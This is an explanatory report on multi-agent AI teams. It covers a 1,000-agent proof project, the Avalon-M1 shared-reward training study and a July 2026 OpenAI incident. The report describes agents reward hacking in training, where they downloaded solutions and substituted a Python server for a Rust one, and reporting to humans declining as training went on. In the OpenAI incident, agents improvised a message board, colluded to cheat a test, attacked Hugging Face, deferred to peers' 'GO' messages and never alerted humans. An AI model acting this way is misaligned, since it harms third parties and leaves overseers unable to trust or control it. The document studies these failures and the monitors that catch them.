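Assigned roles have worked at a much larger scale on a task that splits up well. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The designers assigned one agent to lead and the other 999 to help. They told the lead to split up the problem and the helpers to expect work from it. The team also received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the proof's route and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof.

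That earlier proof had taken dozens of agents and a human researcher 11 days. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state, and they recovered only after moving to a platform that recorded which pieces were ready to work on. In the new run, a shared database did much of this tracking. Agents used it to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work, and it could handle simultaneous entries from all 1,000 of them. Such a database can solve the problem of the two cooks by ensuring that only one copy gets a task when two claim it at the same instant.

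The new team used a third as many output tokens as the old one and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. But it also had a newer model and a head start from the 47 results, and there was no matching team without a leader to compare it with. So the run shows that a thousand copies can work under one leader, but it doesn't show that they needed one.

The lead is a hub by design, so its mistakes could reach every helper. The designers added safety controls that did not rely on the lead. Each agent worked in a sealed environment without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. These controls apply to every copy, so they work without knowing which copy has taken on which job. This matters more when agents organize themselves without permission, as they did in the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

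Dividing the work often helps little on smaller tasks. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams in which a lead agent creates helpers and assigns them parts of a programming task. Teams running GPT 6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. The difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, GPT 6 Sol at medium reasoning effort.

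Practice is one of the main reasons people specialize, but a fresh copy of a model has the same trained abilities as one that has worked on a job for hours. The fresh copy lacks context, and Anthropic points out that passing context to another agent takes about as much work as acting on it. A team of copies therefore gains most from dividing work when it can work on many separate pieces at once, or when each copy has to read so much about its own piece that having another copy start over would be wasteful.

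## Avalon-M1: an organisation of language models trained on one shared reward

The teams of language models in the previous section kept what they learned about working together only as long as their notes lasted. *Avalon-M1*, a November 2026 study by the company General Reasoning, instead trained a language model to work as an organisation. One copy of the model acts as CEO and hires up to eight other copies as specialists, and all of them train on a single shared score. Over 200 training steps, the CEO came to hire more lead engineers and reviewers. The agents learned these roles in training, but each copy's specialisation comes from its context.

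### How the organisation works

The model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them at a time. The researchers started from an open base model by Nvidia and fine-tuned it on 38,374 examples of work by another model, GLM-5.2. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in 147 environments, including software projects, betting simulations and scientific problems.

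When a task arrives, the CEO first decides how many specialists to hire within its budget. It gives each one a title such as "Quantitative Analyst", writes its job description and chooses its tools. The CEO can hire and fire throughout the task. The agents share files, a message board and an archive for longer documents. Any agent can also read a teammate's trace, the complete record of what that teammate has read and written, including its reasoning.

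Every organisation has a CEO from the first training step, so the designers built the top of the hierarchy themselves. They left open which specialists the CEO hires, whether one of them becomes an intermediary between the CEO and the rest, and who communicates with whom.

### Training every agent on one score

For each task, the training algorithm compares 16 separate attempts by different organisations. An attempt's reward is the sum of what its members earned:

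$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_N.$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, and $r_k$ is the total reward that agent $k$'s actions earned during the attempt. In a software project, the reward might be the number of tests the program passes. As in Mao and Perrault's method, the algorithm gives all the agents in an attempt the same credit, based on how their joint reward compares with the average of the 16 attempts. It does not estimate each agent's contribution.

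A specialist that wasted three hours in a winning organisation gets the same reward as the one that wrote the winning code. But useless behaviour also appears in losing organisations, so its effect on training tends to cancel out over many attempts, while helpful behaviour is more common among the winners. The method therefore needs many attempts. Each training step used 200 groups of 16 attempts (3,200 in total) at first, and up to 900 groups (14,400 attempts) later. The researchers still describe this as small for such a noisy signal, and they doubt whether the method alone would work for hundreds of agents.

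A shared score alone gives an organisation no reason to work in parallel. If one agent could finish a program in ten hours and five agents could finish it in three, both would earn the same reward. The researchers therefore set a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. Many of the tasks give partial credit, so an organisation keeps what it has earned when time runs out. As an invented example, suppose a single agent passes 100 tests an hour, while an organisation spends half an hour on hiring and planning and then passes 300 an hour. The single agent would win by 50 tests to none with a half-hour limit, but the organisation would win by 450 to 200 with a two-hour limit. In a typical training step, between 35% and 50% of attempts ran until the limit.

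The researchers also penalised the CEO for hiring fewer specialists than its budget allowed. This penalty partly determined the size of the organisations, so their size is weak evidence of the effects of a shared reward. The penalty did not depend on which jobs the specialists had, so the mix of jobs is better evidence.

### How one policy can learn several jobs

In Cleanup, Mao and Perrault's seven agents harvested almost nothing when they all trained one shared adapter. Avalon's agents share all their weights and still divide the work, probably because their contexts differ much more. Each specialist starts with its own job description, which serves the same purpose as the label "cook A" or "cook B" in Terry and colleagues' proof.

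Training can change the division of labour by changing whom the CEO hires. The model writes the CEO's plans, titles and job descriptions, so they receive credit like everything else it writes. If organisations with a verifier tend to beat others at the same task, training makes the CEO more likely to hire one.

Training also changes how agents act once they have a role. The verifier's actions receive the same credit as the CEO's, so the update changes what the network does after reading a verifier's job description. If the winning verifiers reran every test themselves, later verifiers will do so more often. As verifiers improve, hiring one becomes more worthwhile. The researchers compare the shared weights to a gene pool in which successful roles spread together with the behaviour that made them successful.

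### The jobs that became more common

In the 15 environments where organisations built software, lead engineers made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 training steps. Their share then rose steadily to 11%. Titles for reviewing work, such as verifier, critic or auditor, rose from 13% to 26% of hires. Most of that increase came from verifiers, who went from 8% to 19%.

The changes depended on the kind of task. This table gives them in percentage points, both for the training environments and for benchmarks that the researchers kept out of training:

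| Kind of task | Training environments | Benchmarks outside training |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Building −25.8, leading +11.5, verifying +13.5 | Building −7.7, leading +4.8, verifying +5.1 |
| Science | Research −14.3 | Research −17.7, writing +9.3, verifying +9.0 |
| Deep research | Research −10.9, verifying +6.4 | Research −11.5, verifying +7.4, writing +5.5 |
| Business | Risk +5.8, building −4.2, execution −2.3 | Strategy and planning +7.2 |

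The software changes went in the same direction in all 15 environments, so a few unusual projects cannot explain them. The longer time limit does not fully explain them either. On EdgeBench, a set of long research and engineering tasks not used in training, organisations had the same 12-hour limit at every stage, and titles containing "lead" still rose from about 2% to 8.2% of hires.

The organisations' plans changed along with their mix of job titles. The titles by themselves might mean little, since Orogat and colleagues found that a job title alone hardly changes what a single agent achieves. The Avalon-M1 researchers had a language model classify the opening plans in 7,906 attempts at software projects. The share of plans that split the program into components and gave them to different builders fell from 71% early in training to 36% by the end, while the share in which one agent owned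 the code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. The organisations had moved from dividing work by area of the code, as Anthropic's game builders did by keeping to their own files, towards dividing it by type of task.

All of this comes from one training run. A second run might produce the same jobs, because the task favours them, or a different arrangement that works equally well.

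### The lead engineer as a hub

In early organisations, every specialist typically reported to the CEO, but in later ones a lead engineer typically built the first version of the program and others extended it. In software teams with at least three specialists, each specialist read the lead's trace 15 times as often as another teammate's and messaged the lead 3.3 times as often. In 78% of teams, the others contacted the lead more than any other agent. The CEO read the lead's trace 25 times as often as another specialist's.

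Yet the lead spent little time managing. It made twice as many tool calls that directly produced work as the other specialists, and only 6.5% of its calls were for coordination, compared with 31% of theirs. The researchers liken this to the "surgical team" in Fred Brooks's writing on software projects, in which one person does the central work and the others support it. During a project to write a chess program, the lead reported to the CEO that 1,150 of 1,270 tests now passed. It then sorted the remaining failures into three groups and named the teammate working on each. After that, the CEO had little reason to read those teammates' traces.

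*Avalon-M1* connects the rise of the hierarchy to theories about the cost of communication. Suppose each contact takes up a fraction $c$ of an agent's time. In a group of $n$ agents where everyone talks to everyone, and in one where communication follows a tree, the average share of time that goes on coordination is

$$u_{\text{all}} = c(n-1), \qquad u_{\text{tree}} = \frac{2c(n-1)}{n}.$$

The second formula holds because a tree has $n-1$ links and each link takes up the time of two agents. With nine agents, each has eight contacts under the first formula and an average of 1.8 under the second. The measured share of working time spent on coordination rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight. The tree formula fits this curve well, while the other fits worse than a flat line. This comparison depends on counting use of the shared archive as coordination.

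However, this does not explain why the organisations needed a lead. A CEO with eight specialists who report only to the CEO is also a tree with eight links, and the formula gives the same result for it as for an organisation with a lead in the middle. A lead may reduce the demands on the CEO's attention, or it may help to have one agent that knows the whole program. Testing these explanations would require comparing similar organisations with and without a lead.

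The researchers acknowledge they do not know how much the new ways of organising contributed to performance. A removal test would also help, by firing the lead halfway through and measuring how far the organisation falls behind. The replacement would run the same weights and could read the old lead's trace, so the organisation might lose only the time the replacement needs to catch up.

### What the hub does to internal checking

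When a team had a lead, the CEO read the other specialists' traces 89% less often than it read those of comparable specialists in teams without a lead. The CEO therefore depends on the lead for most of what it knows about the work. If the lead overlooks a mistake or describes a teammate's work wrongly, the CEO is less likely to find out.

At the same time, the specialists checked one another more. The researchers counted a message as a peer review if it evaluated a teammate's work and gave a verdict. The share of organisations with at least one such review rose from 40% to 67%. Some reviews were thorough. In a task to design an optical component, the verifier recalculated all 30 test cases and found that a teammate's design failed every optical requirement. In a betting task, an analyst independently tested a teammate's prediction model and found that it lost money. The analyst reported this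 to the CEO, and the CEO stopped the betting. Other reviews were wrong, such as one that wrongly corrected a ring of four carbon atoms to a ring of three.

Checking therefore shifted from the CEO towards the specialists. But specialists mostly learn to find errors that lower the score. A reviewer shares the organisation's reward, so it has no incentive to object to a trick that raises that reward. It also has the same weights as the agent whose work it reviews, so it may have the same blind spots.

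Such tricks were common in training. One organisation had to write a database server in Rust, and its program started a server written in Python instead. In one set of coding tasks, the researchers removed the official solutions from the files, and agents in 24 of 66 sessions then downloaded them from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. The researchers found these problems by auditing logs from outside the organisation, and such audits remain necessary however many verifiers a CEO hires. The lead's trace is a good place to start because it contains the fullest account of the work. But an auditor who reads only that trace would miss whatever the lead missed, so the traces that the CEO now rarely opens also need to be sampled regularly.

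### What the organisation achieves with the same number of tokens

An organisation of nine agents uses far more tokens than one agent, so the researchers compared it with two other ways of spending them. They made a single agent keep working until it had produced as many tokens as the organisation. They also ran eight agents separately and had another copy of the model choose one of their answers. These are average scores on the 14 benchmarks where they tested all four arrangements:

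| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2% |
| One agent with as many tokens as the organisation | 55.9% |
| Eight separate agents, one answer chosen | 55.5% |
| Organisation with up to eight specialists | 56.3% |

Most of the gain therefore comes from using more tokens rather than from organising the work. On the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the ordinary single agent, a single agent given extra tokens recovered about four fifths of the gain. That figure leaves out the three benchmarks where the organisation did badly. Across all 14, the single agent with extra tokens recovered about nine tenths.

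The organisation's clearer advantage is speed. The researchers estimate that it took about a third as long as the single agent with extra tokens and a little over half as long as the eight separate agents. For example, it took 48 minutes per problem on advanced mathematical proofs, while the single agent took 132. A developer who can wait longer could get nearly the same scores without creating an organisation that has to be monitored.

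The benefit also depended on the task. The organisation scored 37.0% on JobBench, a benchmark of professional work, compared with 21.4% for one ordinary agent. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it scored 41.6%, while the single agent scored 48.3%. In long training tasks, doubling the number of specialists raised the amount of code by only about a third. The increase was larger for open-ended tasks than for those with a fixed specification. This fits Mieczkowski and colleagues' argument that extra agents help only to the extent that they can work at the same time.

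Learning to use the organisation also seems to matter. Nvidia's own model, trained from the same base, scored 2.7 points lower on average as an organisation than as a single agent in the same software. This comparison does not show whether leads and verifiers made the difference, because the two models' training differed in every respect.

### Fewer reports to humans

The researchers also tested whether the agents would do something harmful as a group, and whether they would tell a human about it. They based the scenarios on the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which no agent alerted a human. They tested ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from step 50 to step 200, and ran each scenario 30 times on each checkpoint.

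In one scenario, eight agents could take control from a human committee or report their concerns to an independent inspector. In another, engineers had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report for a product and whether to tell the regulator. In the last, other agents pressed the agents being tested to join an attack on a simulated service that hosts AI models, which would earn them credit for a task they could not solve. The agents being tested could alert the team running the evaluation.

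| Scenario | Refused the harmful act | Reported it at step 50 | Reported it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | All agents | 100% of runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 onwards |
| Falsified safety report | At least 99% of engineers | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | All agents | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, at most 3% from step 150, 0% from step 186 |

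Refusal stayed almost universal, but reporting fell and stayed low in two of the three scenarios. In the safety-report scenario it recovered, and the difference between steps 50 and 200 is not statistically significant. With 30 runs, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but the fall from 77% is much too large to be chance. (In the last three cyberattack tests, a different version of the model controlled the agents that applied the pressure. Reporting had already collapsed by then.)

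In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97–100% of runs until step 180, though this fell to 70% at step 200. Over the same training, agents became more attentive to their teammates. The share of team attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help another rose from 10% to nearly 60%. The researchers call the combination of refusing to do harm and not telling outsiders "organisational insularity".

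The result also makes a single safety test less reliable. A developer who tested the safety-report scenario at step 170 would have found that fewer than four in ten engineers contacted the regulator, but nearly seven in ten did so twenty steps later.

*Avalon-M1* hypothesises that agents became biased towards their immediate surroundings because training never rewarded them for reporting to anyone outside the organisation, but it states that its experiments do not isolate this cause. The explanation is plausible, since nearly every message that raised an agent's reward in training went to a teammate. But outside reporting went unrewarded throughout training, so the missing reward alone cannot explain why reports to the regulator recovered. The time limit might also discourage anything that does not advance the task. The paper mentions earlier work in which single agents reported wrongdoing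 less often when their tasks were more complex or when they had other options, so such a decline may not require an organisation.

No experiment links the fall in reporting to the roles either. The timing gives some reason to doubt that lead engineers caused it. In the takeover scenario, reporting had already collapsed by step 100, while leads were still only about 1% of hires at step 80. Leads could still have contributed, because agents with a superior might pass concerns upwards and leave the rest to someone else. A direct test would place the same version of the model in the same scenario with and without a lead. Another would train two organisations that differ only in that one earns rewards for justified reports to humans. The researchers plan to try rewarding such reports.

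### Cooperation when others may not cooperate

The same model also played several collective-action games. In the stag hunt, eight agents each choose between a stag, which pays the most but only if at least six choose it, and a hare, which always pays 4. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% over training. In their reasoning, the agents increasingly cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but they did not express more self-interest.

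In a game where each agent could contribute to a common fund, agents at step 100 contributed an average of 81% of what they had. This fell to 31% at step 150 and was a little over 50% at the end. When agents could punish those who did not contribute, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. The model cooperated when the rules enforced cooperation but became less willing to rely on trust, so training on a shared reward did not make it generally cooperative. It did become less hostile in a different game, where the share of tokens agents spent on harming a rival team fell from 56% to about 2% and then rose to 10–12%.

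An assigned role can also fail because agents refuse it. In one of the games, a crew of eight has too little air, and two members have to leave so that the others can survive. In two of the 30 runs at step 200, the crew drew lots, but nobody could enforce the result. Most of the agents chosen refused to go, and the air ran out.

### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, takes a different approach with its Kimi models. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training an orchestrator, an agent that splits up a task and creates sub-agents to work on the parts. Reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator, not the sub-agents. According to the Prompt Engineering Guide, a tutorial website, the sub-agents come from fixed intermediate versions of the model, and training treats their work as observations for the orchestrator. On the Kimi website, Moonshot says it allows up to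 100 sub-agents and defines no roles in advance.

Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. A correct final answer does not show that every sub-agent worked well, so it is hard to know which ones to reward. Training all the agents at once can also be unstable. Freezing the sub-agents at least keeps the orchestrator's conditions from shifting as they did for the two cooks.

The drawback of freezing the sub-agents is that only hiring and delegation can improve. Kimi's orchestrator can learn to create a verifier, but the verifier cannot learn to verify better, and the other sub-agents cannot learn to consult a lead. In Avalon-M1, training changes both which specialists the CEO hires and how they act. Its average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, so a system can improve without freezing its specialists, at least with nine agents and thousands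 of attempts per training step.

The two methods also encourage parallel work differently. Avalon-M1 uses the time limit and the penalty for unfilled positions. *Kimi K2.5* uses a measure called critical steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains that this measure distinguishes real parallel progress from work that only looks parallel. The penalty for unfilled positions cannot make that distinction, because an idle specialist still fills a position.

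Freezing the sub-agents has a practical advantage for safety, because a developer can test them once and know that later training of the orchestrator will not change their weights. The orchestrator may still learn to give them instructions that the test did not cover. In Avalon-M1, any update can alter how every role behaves, so a test of the verifier at step 150 may no longer hold at step 200.

### Whether the shared reward causes the hierarchy

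The rise of the lead engineer coincided with training on a shared reward, but several other factors could have caused it. The base model had already learned from human writing about companies, and the fine-tuning examples came from another language model. The designers imposed a CEO, a rising time limit and a penalty for small organisations. Hierarchies can also appear without such training. A team of a hundred copies of Claude Opus 5.5 settled into two tiers during a task.

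These additional training runs would help separate the causes:

| Training run | What it would mean if leads still became common |
|---|---|
| Reward each agent only for its own results | The shared reward is not necessary |
| Train a single agent with the same computing power, then let it run organisations | General improvement is enough |
| Train the CEO and freeze the specialists | Learning whom to hire is enough |
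| Keep the time limit constant and drop the penalty for unfilled positions | Neither of these is necessary |
| Start with equal agents and no CEO | The imposed hierarchy is not necessary |

The most important of these is the run with individual rewards, because it would change only the reward. If leads became common only under the shared reward, across several runs with different random seeds, that would be good evidence that the shared reward causes the hierarchy. The researchers say they lacked the computing power for a matched single-agent run.

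In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) ran some of these controls on a smaller scale. They trained teams of four identical language models with no leader or assigned roles. In one task, each agent received a private number, and at least one agent had to submit the complete sorted list. Teams succeeded 93% of the time with a shared reward, but only 13% of the time when each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list. Sending a number helped only the other agents, so many waited for the others to send theirs first and eventually stopped sending anything.

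In the other task, the agents searched a branching maze for an exit. Individual rewards worked about as well as a shared one, because any agent could find the exit alone and benefited from its teammates' reports. Turning off messages reduced the success rate by 19 percentage points. With messages, agents claimed different branches and reported the ones they had finished. They had learned in training how to divide the search, but decided during the task who would search which branch.

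In the number task, agents trained on the shared reward each learned to send their number to everyone about once, so messages were spread evenly rather than concentrated in a hub. In the control versions, a few agents sent most of the messages. A shared reward is therefore not enough to create a hierarchy. A central builder may be more useful for a large program because the parts have to fit together, whereas each agent in the number task holds one equally important piece of information. The evidence from Jha and colleagues is limited to small models, two tasks and one training run per condition, but it suggests that a developer who wants to avoid a hub should look at the task and the imposed CEO as well as the reward.

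## The July 2026 OpenAI incident: coordinators, recruiters and volunteers

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on AI agents that it meant to keep isolated. The agents found a shared message board, cooperated to cheat the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

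OpenAI never intended these agents to meet and gave them no organisation, so their roles arose during the task, whereas Avalon-M1's designers gave every organisation a CEO. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were being tested, not trained, so each copy's weights stayed the same and most of the specialization was context-level. Which model an agent ran on may still have mattered somewhat, since copies of GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 10% of the agents in the main set of transcripts but only about 5% of the attackers.

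Each agent had its own task, so at first there was no joint work to divide. But many tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and a general method of fooling the scoring program would have helped every stuck agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had.

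### How the roles formed

The board began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About ten hours after the board started, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder but a much larger remaining budget, so it could work for much longer before it had to submit an answer. The founder sent a file of findings and unfinished projects to this agent, which took over the work.

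This second agent became the board's lead coordinator. It reasoned that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and that it should delegate, and it sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. An equal share among the hundreds of agents on the board would have been well under 1%.

Agents that took the lead coordinator's assignments often passed parts of them on, so its influence went well beyond the agents it contacted directly. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. The lead coordinator was a hub, but a weaker one than Avalon's lead engineers, because most assignments on the board came from other agents.

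Some of the agents below the coordinator became workstream owners, each responsible for one line of research. Others became recruiters. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so the coordinator had long-running agents look for agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

One such line of experiments shows how these roles fitted together. Agents were to submit their work, which also ended their runs, so that the group could learn about the scoring. A few agents with short budgets tried this on July 9, and then interest faded. The lead coordinator read their reports, decided the work was a priority and assigned three owners in turn, telling them to recruit volunteers. Many attempts on July 10 failed. Early the next day, a new recruit, with technical help from several other agents, sent back part of the information they wanted. No single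 agent could have done this, because an agent that submitted its work was no longer running to use the result.

Agents could also become coordinators by making a discovery. On July 11, an agent that made a breakthrough in the attack quickly became one of the main coordinators, and it and several others began assigning agents to particular "lanes". The original lead coordinator's share of all assignments fell from around 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11, as it became less active and other coordinators took over.

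Most agents joined without needing orders. The investigators had AI models classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 hoped to get access to the scoring program or learn about it, and 25 mentioned being assigned to the attack or wanting to divide the labour. An agent could give several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classifications closely. Many newcomers chose a line of work that was already under way.

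### What sorted agents into roles

Copies of one model became coordinators, recruiters or volunteers who sacrificed their own tasks, mainly because their circumstances differed. Three circumstances recur in the investigators' examples: when an agent arrived, how much budget it had left, and whether its own task already seemed lost.

An agent's arrival time affected what work was left for it to do. The founder had nobody to ask, so it started a board. When the lead coordinator arrived, there was already a file of results to build on and enough agents to direct. By July 11, newcomers found a large project with unfilled jobs.

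Agents with large budgets were better suited to long jobs such as coordinating, because a coordinator has to keep running long enough to receive reports and reassign work. The founder handed over its projects specifically because its successor had more time. In its technical report, OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to take part in the board at all. An agent near the end of its budget was less useful as a coordinator, but it also had less to lose from a risky experiment.

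A simple decision rule shows how identical agents could make opposite choices. Suppose an experiment will certainly ruin the volunteer's own task but lead to $B$ extra successes among the others, and that an agent values another's success at a fraction $w$ of its own. If its chance of passing its own task is $p$, it should volunteer when

$$p < wB.$$

In an invented example with $B=2$ and $w=0.05$, an agent volunteers if its own chance of success is below 10%. It keeps working when it has plenty of time and a 60% chance, but volunteers when it is nearly out of time and its chance has dropped to 5%. Agents with the same values can therefore behave differently because their chances differ.

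Some of them reasoned much this way. One agent had a very large budget left but believed it had already disqualified itself. When other agents urged it to try an experiment that would end its run, it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that had first proposed this kind of experiment prepared one too, but cancelled it minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

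Recruiters exploited this reasoning. When one agent tried to postpone an experiment it had agreed to, another told it that its score was already lost, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should keep its word. The reluctant agent apparently gave in, though the investigators could not confirm that it went through with it.

Many of these sacrifices were based on a false belief. The agents thought the scoring program would disqualify them for obtaining an answer improperly, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version did not check for this. Some volunteers therefore gave up tasks they could have passed. A false belief that spreads through a group can produce roles as effectively as a real difference between its members.

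In Cleanup, selfish learners soon left others to do the work that earned no reward, but the investigators noticed no such free riding in this incident. One reason may be that these agents were not learning from rewards during the test, so when one sacrificed its own task, neither it nor the other copies became less likely to do so again. If developers trained agents on runs like these and rewarded each one only for its own task, volunteering would probably become rarer.

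The evidence on sorting consists of individual cases. OpenAI gave the agents budgets of different sizes, so a stronger test would be to compare roles across budgets. That would be close to an experiment if OpenAI set the budgets without regard to the tasks. But outsiders cannot make the comparison, because OpenAI redacted the budget sizes from the published report.

### How much the investigators could check

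Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read most of this material, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent, for example, overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart.

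The investigators also warn that the AI agents doing the analysis often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were studying, and so may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. An agent that called itself the owner of a workstream may have had little control over it, and an analyst that took the title at face value would describe the group as more organised than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them, though they found no case of this.

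The investigators chose 100 messages at random and had AI agents search for their authors. The agents found the likely author of 99. The investigators conclude that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, so the overall scale is well established. The figure of 10% for the lead coordinator is less certain, because it comes from comparing counts that used two different ways of identifying an assignment.

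The role structure is one of the less thoroughly studied parts of the incident. The investigators searched all the transcripts for team structures but did not have time to read much of the resulting analysis. They also did not measure how long agents kept their roles. Their software sorted messages into 56 kinds of work, so someone with access to the data could calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence and see whether the agents really specialized or mostly moved together from one project to the next. The second is a serious possibility, because more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began soon joined it.

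### Where coordination broke down

The agents developed rules for sharing work. An agent could claim a job as its owner, post "HOLD" to make others wait, or post "VETO" to block a proposal. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The job was no longer tied to the agent that held it, and a teammate could fill in as a deputy would in a human organisation.

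But no one could enforce these rules. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent. Another found that someone had overwritten its work even though it had asked them to wait. OpenAI also describes an agent that kept blocking another team's queue with its automated processes and ignored requests to pause.

An agent with authority could also spread its mistakes to others. After two waves of unexplained restarts, one agent predicted when the next wave would come and persuaded others to speed up their experiments in preparation, but no restarts came at that time. In an earlier case, agents encouraged a volunteer to test whether it could trigger a restart deliberately. The volunteer's run ended, and the others then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

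The board did not verify names either, and on July 13 an agent accidentally posted as someone else and triggered an unintended action. Agents responded by cryptographically signing important messages so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one recipient apparently acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

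These failures make it hard to say how much the division of labour helped. The agents reached some results that none could have reached alone, but in the period investigated, they never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. Wijk and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination advanced the agents' goals and how much distracted from them.

Some agents acted as a check on the others. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied. A few declined to take part in the attack. No agent told a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, as if the board were the proper authority.

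### When the coordinators disappeared

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. An external process probably ended their runs, since the agents had not discussed a shared deadline. GPT-5.6 Sol had identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all of them were no longer active by early that day. Activity directed at Hugging Face then fell sharply.

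This looks like a removal test with a dramatic result, but the coordinators were not the only thing that changed. Many ordinary participants vanished with them, which would have reduced activity even if the coordinators had contributed nothing. The attack had also failed to produce the information about scoring that most agents wanted, so those that remained had less reason to continue. Wijk and colleagues attribute the decline to both the lost runs and the lack of useful results. (Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13, but activity had already dropped by then.)

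A cleaner test would stop only the coordinators in one group of agents and the same number of randomly chosen agents in another. If the first group slowed down much more, the coordinators themselves would have mattered. The test would need a properly sealed environment and a harmless task.

Some signs suggest that the group could replace its coordinators. The attack grew while the original lead coordinator's share of assignments shrank. On July 13, after the top eleven had gone, another agent became an important coordinator, this time mostly of work directed at OpenAI's own systems. Another copy could take over, as with the cooks that share a network, and could use its predecessors' notes, which were still on the board.

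Deleting the notes did not stop agents from organising again either. Agents had used an earlier board until July 6, when OpenAI rebuilt the system that held it, which erased their messages. The tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had created new boards. Each agent's role depended on its context, but the readiness to seek out and work with other agents came from the model.

### Training to work with other agents

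OpenAI traces that readiness partly to training. Its leading models learn to launch a few subagents, delegate tasks to them and exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI trained the main model in the incident to collaborate with other agents, among other abilities. When OpenAI reviewed past training runs, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised their own communication channels, and training had reinforced this. OpenAI believes the agents first did this because they generalized from training with the official tool, where working with other agents helps.

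In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't show that training with subagents was the cause. OpenAI also says that the model trained while agents were using an unauthorized message board, so it may have learned directly that such boards are useful, regardless of what it had learned about subagents.

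In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a blog post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson writes that OpenAI believes training models to serve as subagents played an important role in making them defer to other agents. OpenAI is more cautious in its own two accounts. It attributes the improvised communication to multi-agent training and says separately that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents. The link between subagent training and deference is plausible because a subagent's job is to carry out another agent's instructions, and an assignment on the board closely resembles such an instruction.

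In one example of such deference from OpenAI, an agent was about to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because it recognized that this was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorization and continued, although the sender had no more right than it did to approve the action.

However, agents also ignored requests to pause, vetoed proposals and declined to join, so they did not obey everything they read. Agents may often have followed instructions because the instructions were useful to them. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it would have been more willing than most to accept its suggestions.

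Wijk and colleagues do not establish what in training caused the behaviour, since their agreement with OpenAI put that question outside their scope. They mention one researcher's suggestion that training to collaborate might explain why agents accepted assignments, but they did not investigate it. They also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible after the incident.

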